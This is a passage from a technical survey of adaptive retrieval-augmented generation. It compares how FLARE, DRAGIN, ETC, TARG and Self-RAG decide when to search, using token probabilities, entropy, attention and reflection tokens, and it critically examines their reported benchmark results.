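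Placing new documents at the front of the prompt also adds computation. A language model normally keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. *Cache-Craft* (2025) explains that a system can reuse these results for a new prompt only up to the point where it first differs from the old one. FLARE changes the beginning of the prompt at every search, so the model can't reuse the results and has to reprocess the answer so far, which grows with every sentence.

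*Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (2026) measured the effect by comparing FLARE with a method that adds knowledge through extra network parameters without changing the prompt. The alternative was about three times faster and used 1.6 to 1.9 times less graphics-card memory, mainly because it could reuse its cache. An ordinary single search could require even less computation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested new model designs that process the documents separately from the question and answer, so that replacing the documents would not affect the rest.

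The total number of searches is also hard to predict. *AB-RAG* (2026) criticizes FLARE for setting no limit on it. A long answer on an obscure subject may trigger a search at every sentence, or several per sentence if the system generates a question for each doubtful phrase.

### Low probability as a sign of missing knowledge

Jiang and colleagues justified the trigger by stating that language models tend to be well calibrated, so a low probability often indicates a lack of knowledge. The work they cited only partly supports this.

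*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), cited in the FLARE paper, found good calibration in models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, where the model was shown all the options and answered with a letter. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to show the options first, because otherwise the model could word the same answer in several ways. FLARE takes its probabilities from free text, where that problem remains. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), also cited, tested whether three earlier models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated on question answering. The answer was "a relatively emphatic no", although the researchers then found ways to improve calibration.

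FLARE can still work with a poorly calibrated model if the operator sets θ well. Discrimination matters more, meaning whether false sentences contain less probable tokens than true ones. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on the same model, text-davinci-003, in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. They had it write articles on 150 topics, checked the first five sentences of each by hand, and found that 47.5% of those sentences were false.

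They then ranked the sentences by their least probable token, as FLARE does, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are actually false, averaged over all possible thresholds. A random ranking would score about 0.475, and ranking by the least probable token scored only slightly higher, at 0.568. The score rose to 0.623 when they considered only tokens in each sentence's key concepts, such as names, dates and places. Part of the weakness therefore comes from improbable words that have nothing to do with the facts.

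A weak signal can be useful if the system verifies the doubtful claim before changing the sentence. Varshney and colleagues' system turns each improbable concept into a yes-or-no question, searches the web for the answer and repairs the sentence only if the check fails. It reduced the share of false sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%. When the check wrongly flagged a true sentence, the repair made it false only about 3% of the time. FLARE has no such check, so a false alarm leads directly to a rewrite.

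*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan et al., 2026) tested the least-probable-token score on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.75 on four question-answering sets, but was 0.43 and 0.49, no better than guessing, on two collections of longer responses with human labels. Length is one likely reason. If each token in a correct text has an independent 2% chance of falling below the threshold, a 10-token text triggers a false alarm 18% of the time and a 30-token text 45% of the time. In the question-answering tests, a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers also flagged 40% of the right answers in the shortest quarter of responses and 67% in the longest quarter.

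These figures probably make FLARE look worse than it is, because FLARE checks one sentence at a time instead of a whole response. The models that scored the longer responses also had not always written them. The sentence-level result from Varshney and colleagues is closer to what FLARE does, but it too shows only a modest signal.

High probability does not guarantee knowledge either. On one of the collections of longer responses, Qiao and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of the responses without errors. It caught only 3.6% of the faulty responses that the model had scored as highly probable overall. FLARE would accept such text without a search. More searching does not always address the cause, because models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge, as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents. *HACK* (2025) accordingly treats knowledge and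 certainty as two separate dimensions of error. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) estimates uncertainty from the model's training text instead of its internal signals.

Even a warranted search can start too late. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) examined 100 cases from DRAGIN, a later system that also monitors individual tokens, and found that in about 33% of them the search began only after the answer had already gone wrong. FLARE is less prone to this because it rewrites the whole sentence, including the words before the improbable one. But it never revises a sentence it has already accepted. If the model confidently names the wrong director of a film in one sentence and is uncertain about that person's date of birth in the next, FLARE looks up the wrong person's date of birth.

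## Reading token uncertainty more carefully

A token can be improbable because the model has several good ways to word the same fact, and FLARE's threshold cannot distinguish this from missing knowledge. Later methods use the same token probabilities but try to avoid triggering a search when the uncertainty is harmless.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the text so far is "After the war she became a". The model's probability may be split between different claims, such as one about her profession and one about her children. It may be split between wordings of the same claim, such as "doctor" and "physician", or between conflicting facts, such as "doctor" and "lawyer". Only uncertainty about the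 fact suggests that the sentence may be false.

Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), removes the other two kinds. For each word the model writes, it is a fraction:

CCP = P(candidates with the same meaning as the written word) / P(candidates that make the same type of claim)

The system substitutes up to ten of the most probable candidates for the word in the claim. A small classifier classifies how each new version relates to the original. If the new version implies the original, the candidate has the same meaning and counts in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. If the new version contradicts the original, the candidate makes the same type of claim with different content and counts only in the denominator. If the new version does neither, the candidate belongs to some other claim, and the system ignores it.

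Here are invented probabilities for two models that both write "doctor":

| Candidate | Relation to "doctor" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | the written word | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| physician | same meaning | 0.25 | 0 |
| lawyer | contradicts it | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| teacher | contradicts it | 0 | 0.20 |
| mother | neither | 0.30 | 0.20 |

FLARE treats the two models alike, because both give "doctor" a probability of 0.40. CCP is (0.40 + 0.25) / (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.93 for model A and 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.50 for model B. Model A's probability was mostly split between synonyms, while model B's was spread across different professions. To score a whole claim, the system multiplies the CCP values of the claim's words and subtracts the product from 1. It gives function words such as "the" a CCP of 1, so they add no uncertainty to the score.

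Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. They had GPT-4 split each text into short claims and used FactScore, an automatic checker with access to Wikipedia, to label the English claims as supported or unsupported. On four models from 2023, CCP detected unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for plain token probability. On 100 claims that people had labeled, CCP reached 0.78, token probability 0.67 and FactScore 0.72, although differences of that size are uncertain with so few claims. CCP added 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting the time to split the text into claims.

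Removing doubt about wording therefore helps only modestly. CCP gave an uncertainty of just 0.141 to "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the annotators had marked false, and the maximum of 1.0 to a true claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute. A model can assign high probability to a false claim, and no way of grouping its candidate words will reveal the error.

Semantic entropy also filters out uncertainty about wording. The system samples several continuations, groups them by meaning and computes entropy over the groups. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that the result still includes uncertainty about which claim to make. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, semantic entropy also takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as token entropy.

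### From doubtful claims to searches

Fadeeva and colleagues used CCP to highlight doubtful claims for a reader. An obvious next step would be to search for each doubtful claim while the model is writing, but most later work on claims does not do this. One obstacle is that most uncertainty measures score a whole response and do not directly apply to a single claim in a long one (*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, 2025). *IUQ* (2026) addresses this by turning each claim into questions that the model answers separately from the original text. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence figure to every claim in a long answer, but uses these figures to decide which claims to keep, not when to search.

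The closest successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026), describes a system that splits a claim into atomic facts and uses a verifier to estimate the probability that a supplied document supports each one. The system searches the web only for facts whose probability falls between two limits, α and β, because the document already settles the others. This trigger works on individual facts, but the system checks existing text, and it measures the verifier's uncertainty rather than the writer's.

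*QuCo-RAG* triggers searches on claims during writing, but doesn't use the model's confidence to do so. *SURE-RAG* (2026), which checks whether retrieved evidence supports each claim in an answer, leaves full coverage of long answers to future work. For now, the main evidence on long answers comes from coarser signals. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, Dhole (2025) found that two uncertainty measures, Degree Matrix Jaccard and Eccentricity, cut the number of searches on long-form questions by almost half, with a slight loss of accuracy.

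### Weighting doubt by attention

DRAGIN keeps the token as its unit but ignores doubt about tokens that matter little to the rest of the text. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, measure this with attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a later one. Each later token spreads a total weight of 1 over the text so far, and a high weight means that it relied heavily on that earlier token. The score for token i is

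S(i) = H(i) × a(i) × s(i)

where H is the entropy at that token, a is the highest attention weight that any later token gives it, and s is 0 for stopwords such as "in" and 1 for all other words. The system searches when any token's score exceeds a threshold.

This example uses the fragment "briefly worked in Oslo", with invented values and a DRAGIN threshold of 0.6. The attention weights come from words later in the sentence.

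| Word | Probability | Entropy (bits) | Highest later attention | Stopword filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| briefly | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 |
| worked | 0.55 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.38 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.96 |

DRAGIN searches because of "Oslo". FLARE with a threshold of 0.4 searches because of "briefly", the only word with a probability below 0.4. If the model had left out "briefly", FLARE would not have searched. Raising its threshold to 0.8 would make "Oslo" trigger a search, but "worked" would trigger one too.

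After the trigger fires, DRAGIN goes through these steps:

1. It cuts the text off at the doubtful token.
2. It looks up how much attention that token paid to each earlier token and selects the n highest.
3. It puts the selected words in their original order and uses them as the search query.
4. It places three retrieved passages before the question, and the model continues from the cut. A later search replaces these passages with new ones.

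The query can include words from anywhere in the preceding text, such as a name from several sentences back. It leaves out the doubtful word because it uses only the words that come before that word. In the Oslo example, FLARE's masking at 0.4 would remove "briefly" and search for the rest, including the guess "Oslo".

DRAGIN's design creates two weaknesses. It keeps everything before the cut, so an earlier mistake in the same sentence stays, whereas FLARE would rewrite the sentence. Attention also measures how much a word influences later words, but not why the model was uncertain about it. If the model is uncertain between "doctor" and "physician" and later words depend heavily on the choice, the score is high even though no fact is missing. DRAGIN also needs the model's attention weights, which some commercial interfaces do not provide.

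### DRAGIN on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Su and colleagues tested DRAGIN on two sizes of Llama 2 and on Vicuna 13B, all from 2023 and now obsolete. They built their own version of each competing method. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, in percent (exact match, or accuracy for StrategyQA):

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.7 | 22.3 | 65.0 | 16.8 |
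| One search | 24.5 | 26.3 | 65.4 | 19.6 |
| Every sentence | 27.0 | 26.7 | 65.5 | 17.1 |
| FLARE | 22.4 | 18.0 | 65.5 | 13.8 |
| DRAGIN | 30.4 | 31.4 | 68.9 | 18.5 |

DRAGIN scored highest in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. FLARE did worse than no search in 9 of the 12, including HotpotQA with the larger Llama 2. This reverses the original results on text-davinci-003, but part of the reversal may come from the reimplementation. The original FLARE always begins with a search on the user's question, so it should average at least one search per question. Su and colleagues recorded averages as low as 0.34, which suggests that their version skipped the opening search or that they didn't count it.

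DRAGIN sometimes searched almost as often as the method that searched at every sentence. On StrategyQA with the larger Llama 2, it searched 4.8 times per question, compared with 4.9 for that method. The difference was larger on HotpotQA, at 3.5 searches compared with 4.6.

To isolate the effect of timing, Su and colleagues tested four triggers on IIRC, always using the last complete sentence as the query. With the larger Llama 2, FLARE's trigger scored 12.8%, searching every few tokens 15.5%, searching every sentence 17.1% and DRAGIN's trigger 18.7%. With Vicuna, the first three scored about 10% and DRAGIN's scored 19.6%. DRAGIN's timing was the best of the four with both models, but a single search at the start, using the question itself as the query, scored higher, at 19.6% with Llama 2 and 21.7% with Vicuna.

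They then kept DRAGIN's timing and varied the query on HotpotQA:

| Query | Llama 2 13B, exact match | Vicuna 13B, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Attended words (DRAGIN) | 31.4 | 28.8 |
| Last sentence without improbable tokens (FLARE) | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| Last sentence | 25.5 | 21.6 |
| Everything so far | 25.2 | 22.1 |
| Last 25 tokens | 24.1 | 21.4 |

Building the query from the attended words added 5 to 6 points over the next-best query. When the query was the last sentence, Llama 2 scored 25.5% with DRAGIN's timing and 26.7% when it searched at every sentence. DRAGIN's advantage over a fixed schedule on HotpotQA therefore came from the query, at least for this model. DRAGIN's timing was still better than FLARE's, since FLARE's query scored 26.2% with DRAGIN's timing and 18.0% with FLARE's.

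Raising DRAGIN's threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 made the system search less often, but exact match stayed between 29.3% and 30.4%. Su and colleagues label this test HotpotQA, but the scores at 0.6 are identical to their 2WikiMultihopQA results, so the label may be wrong. Whichever dataset was used, the result means that an operator can reduce searches with little change in accuracy, and that the exact choice of which tokens trigger a search mattered little.

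### Watching changes in entropy

DRAGIN often reacts late, after the model has already written something false. Entropy-Trend Constraint (ETC), which *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* introduced, tries to catch the problem earlier by watching how entropy changes from word to word. It removes stopwords and then calculates two quantities:

first difference: ΔH(i) = H(i+1) − H(i)

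second difference: Δ²H(i) = H(i+2) − 2H(i+1) + H(i)

The first difference is the change in entropy from one word to the next, and the second difference is the change in the first difference. If the entropies are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 2.7, the first differences are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.8, and the second differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5.

One odd word can produce a large second difference, so ETC averages the latest value with the one before it, giving less weight to whichever is further from the mean so far. In this example the mean is 0.6. The latest value is 0.9 away from it and the previous one is 0.4 away, so their weights are 0.31 and 0.69 and the average is 0.60. The system searches when the absolute value of this average reaches a threshold α. The researchers mostly used values of α between 1.0 and 1.3, so this jump would not start a search.

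The formula does not quite measure rising doubt. The second difference is zero if entropy climbs by the same amount at every word or stays constantly high. Because ETC uses only the size of the second difference, a sudden gain in confidence can trigger a search just as a sudden loss can.

ETC nevertheless did well in its tests on small open models. Its average score over the same four datasets, with F1 included, was 0.344 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 0.307 for DRAGIN. With Vicuna, ETC scored 0.376 and DRAGIN 0.355. With Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, ETC scored 0.420, while DRAGIN scored 0.320, below the 0.375 from a single search. ETC also searched less often, averaging 1.3 searches per question compared with DRAGIN's 3.3. Its results were less consistent on HotpotQA. With the larger Llama 2, DRAGIN beat it by 31.4% to 27.5%. With Llama 3, a single search had a higher exact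 match than ETC, 33.9% to 27.2%, although ETC had the higher F1.

The second difference contributed very little. With the smaller Llama 2, a version of ETC that used only first differences averaged 0.341, 0.003 below the full method. Removing the smoothing lowered the average by 0.010. Most of the gain over DRAGIN therefore came from looking at changes in entropy at all, or from searching less often.

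Three experts judged the timing of searches on 100 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. They found that ETC searched too late in 22% of cases, compared with 33% for DRAGIN, and that 79% of ETC's searches and 95% of DRAGIN's were redundant. The paper defines a redundant search as one made when the model could have answered correctly without it. The redundancy figures are hard to reconcile with that definition, because no model tested answered more than 19% of 2WikiMultihopQA correctly without searching. The experts probably counted every search that failed to improve the answer as redundant. The paper does this in another analysis, where only 10 of the 54 searches that DRAGIN made at the first token led to a better answer.

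### Deciding once from a short draft

TARG (Training-free Adaptive Retrieval Gating) makes a single decision before the answer begins. In the method that Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, propose, the model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without documents, and the system computes one uncertainty score from them. If the score is above a threshold, the system searches once with the user's question and the model answers with the results. Otherwise the model answers from stored knowledge. There are three versions of the score, which Wang and colleagues call gates. Each is an average over the k tokens of the draft:

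- The entropy gate averages the entropy at each token.
- The margin gate uses g, the gap between the logits of the two most probable tokens, and averages exp(−g/3). A tie gives 1, and a large gap gives a value near 0.
- The variance gate has the model write five drafts with random sampling. At each position it takes the share of drafts that do not have the most common token there.

None of the three separates uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about fact. The variance gate, for example, counts two drafts as disagreeing when they give the same answer in a different word order.

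*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) also decides only once whether to search, but it scores uncertainty from the token probabilities of a complete draft answer. This draft always contains the model's answer, whereas TARG's 20 tokens may contain only an introduction to it. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, accuracy without a search fell steadily as the researchers let the model answer questions with higher uncertainty scores unaided.

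Wang and colleagues report that TARG cut retrieval by 70% to 90% compared with always searching, with equal or better accuracy. With Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, the margin gate searched on 34% of TriviaQA questions, 12% of PopQA questions and 30% of Natural Questions, and scored higher than both fixed policies on all three. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, show exact match followed by the share of questions with a search:

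| Policy | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 80.8 (0%) | 35.2 (0%) | 53.8 (0%) |
| Always search | 67.6 (100%) | 24.8 (100%) | 48.6 (100%) |
| Entropy gate | 74.4 (52.4%) | 28.8 (76.0%) | 55.4 (13.2%) |
| Margin gate | 83.8 (0.1%) | 36.6 (10.8%) | 57.6 (0.8%) |
| Variance gate | 83.6 (0.1%) | 36.4 (8.4%) | 56.8 (2.6%) |

Some of these gains cannot come from retrieval. The margin gate searched on 0.1% of TriviaQA questions, which could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points over never searching, yet it scored 3 points higher. On Natural Questions, it scored 3.8 points higher while searching on 0.8% of questions. The gated runs must have differed from the baseline in some other way, so they are not good evidence that the gates picked the right questions. Always searching also reduced accuracy on all three datasets with both models, so almost any rule that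 rarely searched would have looked good in this setup.

### Why entropy may lose information

Wang and colleagues attribute the entropy gate's weakness to instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned model puts nearly all the probability on one token, so entropies cluster near zero, but the gap between the top two logits still varies as widely as before. With only two candidates, raising the top probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers entropy from 0.08 to 0.01 bits, a tiny change on a scale that runs to 17 bits for a large vocabulary. The same change raises the logit gap from 4.6 to 6.9 and lowers the margin score from 0.22 to 0.10.

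A signal with a narrow range can still be informative, because an operator can set a finer threshold. With two candidates, entropy and the logit gap rank single tokens in the same order. They differ when averaged over a draft, because one token with many plausible wordings can have an entropy of several bits and outweigh 19 confident tokens, whereas its margin score cannot exceed 1. The margin gate is therefore probably less sensitive to a single open choice of words.

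The reported search rates do not fit the explanation well. If Llama 3.1's entropies had shrunk, they should cross a fixed threshold less often. But at the same threshold of 0.80, the entropy gate triggered a search for 76% of PopQA questions with Llama 3.1 and 12% with Qwen2.5. Another test supports the explanation better. Wang and colleagues sorted questions into ten groups by each score. Accuracy without searching fell steadily or almost steadily as the margin and variance scores rose, while the trend for entropy was weaker, especially with Llama 3.1.

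### Whether uncertain questions benefit

TARG can beat both fixed policies only if searches help on average above the threshold and don't help on average below it. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing each model's answers with and without documents. The table shows the share of all questions that had a high margin score and for which a search changed whether the answer was right.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B, helped | Qwen2.5 7B, harmed | Llama 3.1 8B, helped | Llama 3.1 8B, harmed |
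|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4.0% | 2.2% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| TriviaQA | 2.0% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 15.2% |
| PopQA | 7.2% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Wang and colleagues take these results as support for their assumption, partly because few correctable errors had low uncertainty (0.4% to 1.4% of questions for Llama 3.1). But above the threshold, searches did more harm than good in five of the six cases, so the assumption failed there. The margin score identified questions where documents would change the answer, but not whether the change would improve it. The Llama 3.1 figures also cannot come from the thresholds used for the main results, although Wang and colleagues say they do, because those thresholds led to searches on far fewer questions.

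Checking more often did not help in one test on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5, where the system recalculated the margin score at intervals throughout the answer and searched the first time the score crossed the threshold. Each extra check added another chance of a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.3, the share of questions with a search rose from 6.2% to 88.2% and the time per question from about 4 to 21 seconds, while exact match fell from 39.0% to 38.8%.

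The threshold also transferred poorly between datasets. Wang and colleagues applied the best margin threshold for Natural Questions to TriviaQA, with Llama 3.1 and a different retriever. Accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 83.6% after retuning. With that retriever, always searching scored 66.8% and never searching scored 80.8%, so turning retrieval off would have worked much better than reusing the threshold. Wang and colleagues recommend recalibrating on about 100 questions from each new subject area.

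## Training a model to emit a retrieval token

FLARE, DRAGIN and TARG compute a signal from probabilities that any language model produces. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to write a special token when a search would help. The model learns this token the same way it learns words, so the system needs no draft and no separate uncertainty score. FLARE's prompted search calls had a similar aim but relied on a few examples in the prompt. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) treats Self-RAG as an early step toward systems in which the model controls the search.

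### Four kinds of reflection token

Self-RAG adds special tokens, called reflection tokens, to the model's vocabulary. The model uses them to request searches and to grade the retrieved passages and its own text, one segment at a time. In the experiments, a segment is one sentence.

| Kind | Possible values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | yes, no, continue | Whether documents would help with the next segment; "continue" means using the last passage again |
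| Relevance | relevant, irrelevant | Whether a passage contains useful information for the request |
| Support | full, partial, none | Whether the passage backs up the factual statements in the segment |
| Usefulness | 1 to 5 | Whether the reply is helpful, regardless of whether it is true |

### Where the training labels come from

Paying people to label every sentence would have been expensive, so Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 to label a sample and a smaller model to label the rest:

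1. GPT-4 labeled between about 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of token. The researchers checked 20 of each by hand. They agreed with 95% of the retrieval and relevance labels, 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness labels.
2. They trained a critic, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to predict GPT-4's labels. On examples kept out of training, it matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels, 93.5% of support labels, 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels.
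3. The critic added reflection tokens to about 150,000 existing pairs of requests and replies, from general instruction collections and factual datasets such as Natural Questions. Where it predicted that documents would help with a sentence, the system inserted a passage before that sentence, preferably one that was relevant and supported it.
4. They trained the generator, the model that writes the answers, on the resulting text.

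The generator trains by ordinary next-token prediction, maximizing log p(y, r | x), where x is the request, y is the reply and r is the set of reflection tokens. The loss excludes the inserted passages, so the generator learns to use them but not to write them. After training, the generator writes all four kinds of reflection token itself, so the system no longer needs the critic.

The system found passages for the training text by searching with the request and the complete reference reply. After training, it can search with only the request and the text written so far, so the training passages probably fit their sentences better than the passages the generator receives in use.

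### Writing one segment

Suppose a user asks when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out. Self-RAG produces each segment of its reply as follows:

1. The model computes the probabilities of the retrieval tokens. If the result is "no", it writes the next sentence from stored knowledge.
2. If the result is "yes", a dense retriever returns several passages, usually five.
3. The model processes the passages in parallel. For each one it writes a relevance token, a candidate sentence, a support token and a usefulness token.
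4. The system scores the candidates and keeps the best two. It then extends both with further segments and finally returns the reply with the higher score. This procedure is called beam search.

The score of a candidate segment yₜ based on passage d is

f = p(yₜ | x, d, y₍<t₎) + w₁ s(relevance) + w₂ s(support) + w₃ s(usefulness)

where y₍<t₎ is the text so far. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. Each s comes from the probabilities of the reflection tokens, normalized within their kind:

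s(relevance) = p(relevant)

s(support) = p(full) + 0.5 × p(partial)

s(usefulness) = −p(1) − 0.5 × p(2) + 0.5 × p(4) + p(5)

Here are invented values for two passages, one about season 7 and one about season 6:

| | Season 7 passage | Season 6 passage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answer | October 23, 2016 | October 11, 2015 |
| Probability of the text | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Support | 0.80 | 0.25 |
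| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Score | 2.45 | 1.80 |

The season 7 answer scores higher, although the model gave the other answer's text a higher probability. The probability of a long sentence is a product of many factors and is close to zero, so under the formula as written, the choice depends almost entirely on the grades.

An operator can change the weights without retraining. On ASQA, a higher weight for support made the citations more accurate but the text less fluent. The operator can also reject every candidate that the model grades as unsupported.

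The decision to search is adjustable too. The system can search only when the model writes "yes", or it can search whenever

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

Asai and colleagues set the threshold δ to 0.2 for most tasks to encourage frequent retrieval. At that setting, the system can search even when "no" is more than three times as probable as "yes". For ASQA, which requires citations, they set δ to 0, so the system always searched.

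### What the retrieval token predicts

The retrieval labels record whether GPT-4, and later the critic, judged that outside documents would help. No step in the training checked whether the generator already knew the facts. One sample judgment in GPT-4's instructions labels "What is the capital of France?" as needing retrieval, with the explanation that documents can still help even though the answer is widely known. Requests to write a short story and to calculate the area of a circle are labeled "no". These samples mainly separate requests for facts from other requests.

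A label based on the model's knowledge would have to differ between models. Without retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 30.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly and the 13-billion-parameter version answered 38.5%. Asai and colleagues trained generators of both sizes but did not adjust the critic's labels for this difference.

If the generator gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, it is uncertain which label fits the request, but it may assign a high probability to one answer. The token could still track the model's knowledge to some extent, for example if the critic labeled requests about obscure subjects "yes" more often. But the training does not reward the generator for recognizing gaps in its own knowledge.

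*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes Self-RAG as requesting a search when its draft answer is uncertain. This description fits FLARE better. Self-RAG has no draft when it decides whether to retrieve, and it does not measure uncertainty about the answer.

### Results on Llama 2

Asai and colleagues' original tests date from 2023. The most informative comparison is with a version of Llama 2 that they trained on the same requests and replies, but without reflection tokens or passages, and gave retrieved documents at test time. In PubHealth, the model judges whether claims about public health are true, and ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions. The PopQA column covers only 1,399 questions about subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month, and a response counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer.

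| Llama 2 7B | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge | Biographies, FactScore | ASQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 14.7 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 7.9 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 78.2 | 31.0 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 81.2 | 30.0 |

Self-RAG beat the fine-tuned model on every dataset except ASQA, where it scored one point lower. Its citation precision on ASQA was 66.9%, compared with 5.0% for the fine-tuned model. However, the fine-tuned model was not trained to read retrieved passages, so the comparison does not separate the effects of that training, the grading and the decision to search.

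### How much comes from deciding when to search

The ablation tests in *Self-RAG* (2023) help separate these effects by removing or changing one part of the system at a time. They use a 7-billion-parameter generator trained on only 50,000 examples, so the scores differ from those above.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Never search | 24.7 | 73.0 | not tested |
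| Search only when the model writes "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | not tested |
| Always search, use only the top passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Leave the support grade out of the score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| Train without retrieved passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Train without reflection tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |

On PopQA, the full system scored 20.8 points higher than the version that never searched. When the system searched only if the model answered "yes", the gain was just 3.6 points. Always using the top passage gained 17.1 points, so the model must have missed most of the useful searches when deciding on its own. The low threshold made up for this by triggering searches the model would not have chosen.

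The PubHealth results are little evidence either way, because the full system scored only half a point higher than the version that never searched. On ASQA, the full system scored 3.5 points higher than a version that used only the top passage. The system always searches on ASQA, so this gain came from having several passages and choosing among the resulting sentences. That test used only 150 questions, so the difference could be partly chance.

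Testing a version that searched every time but still graded the passages would have shown directly how much the choice of when to search contributed. Without that test, the 3.7-point advantage over using only the top passage on PopQA could come entirely from using and grading more passages. Asai and colleagues varied the search threshold and found that the number of searches changed dramatically on both PopQA and PubHealth. Searching less often reduced accuracy more on PopQA than on PubHealth. The model could therefore skip many searches on PubHealth, but the ablations suggest that skipping them at random would also have reduced accuracy only slightly.

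Self-RAG also seldom answered from stored knowledge on PopQA and TriviaQA. Only 2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for other models that received documents. This fits a system that searches most of the time and prefers text that the passages support.

People who reviewed a small sample of outputs agreed with 90% to 95% of the relevance grades and 85% to 90% of the support grades, but they did not assess the retrieval token. In one error they found, Self-RAG based an answer about the author of a book called *The Lie* on a passage about a different book, Sam Harris's *Lying*, and graded the passage as relevant and fully supporting the answer. Because the same model produces the answer and the grades, both can contain the same mistake.

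### Testing the token on questions that need a search

Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, tested the retrieval token more directly. They collected questions about recent news, rare subjects and invented personal schedules, then kept only the 1,271 for which GPT-4's unaided answer had no words in common with the correct one. A smaller model was unlikely to know the answers either, so a good trigger should have fired on nearly all of them. These are the results for Self-RAG with 7 billion parameters:

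| Rule for searching | Questions with a search | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.25 | 100% | 31.9% |
| δ = 0.5 | 23.0% | 10.6% |
| δ = 0.75 | 0% | 6.0% |
| The model writes "yes" | 0.4% | 6.0% |

When generating freely, without a threshold, the model requested a search for about five of the 1,271 questions. This agrees with the ablation on PopQA, but the labels alone do not explain it. If GPT-4 labeled a question about the capital of France as needing retrieval, a model that had learned its labels well should have searched for almost all of these questions. The rate was also far lower than at a threshold of 0.5, probably because the threshold compares only "yes" with "no", whereas a model generating freely can begin its answer without writing either.

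Every question scored above 0.25, so the default threshold of 0.2 would have triggered a search for all of them. Some of these questions come from the set of 1,399 PopQA questions that Asai and colleagues used. Self-RAG's best-known PopQA score therefore probably reflects searching almost every time, and is weak evidence about selective retrieval.

When Zhang and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters whether it needed to search, it answered yes on 80.3% of the questions. Self-RAG's training apparently led to worse decisions than asking directly, at least without a tuned threshold. But a rule that always searched would have scored 100%, so these figures measure missed retrieval and not needless retrieval.

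### Labels from the model's own answers

A retrieval token can reflect a model's knowledge more closely if the training labels come from that model's own right and wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. If 20 of 30 sampled answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the best prediction was a two-thirds probability of "I know". *KBM* (2024) later applied a similar measure to retrieval, the share of correct answers among 30 samples. When that share was above 0.8, many searches did not change the result.

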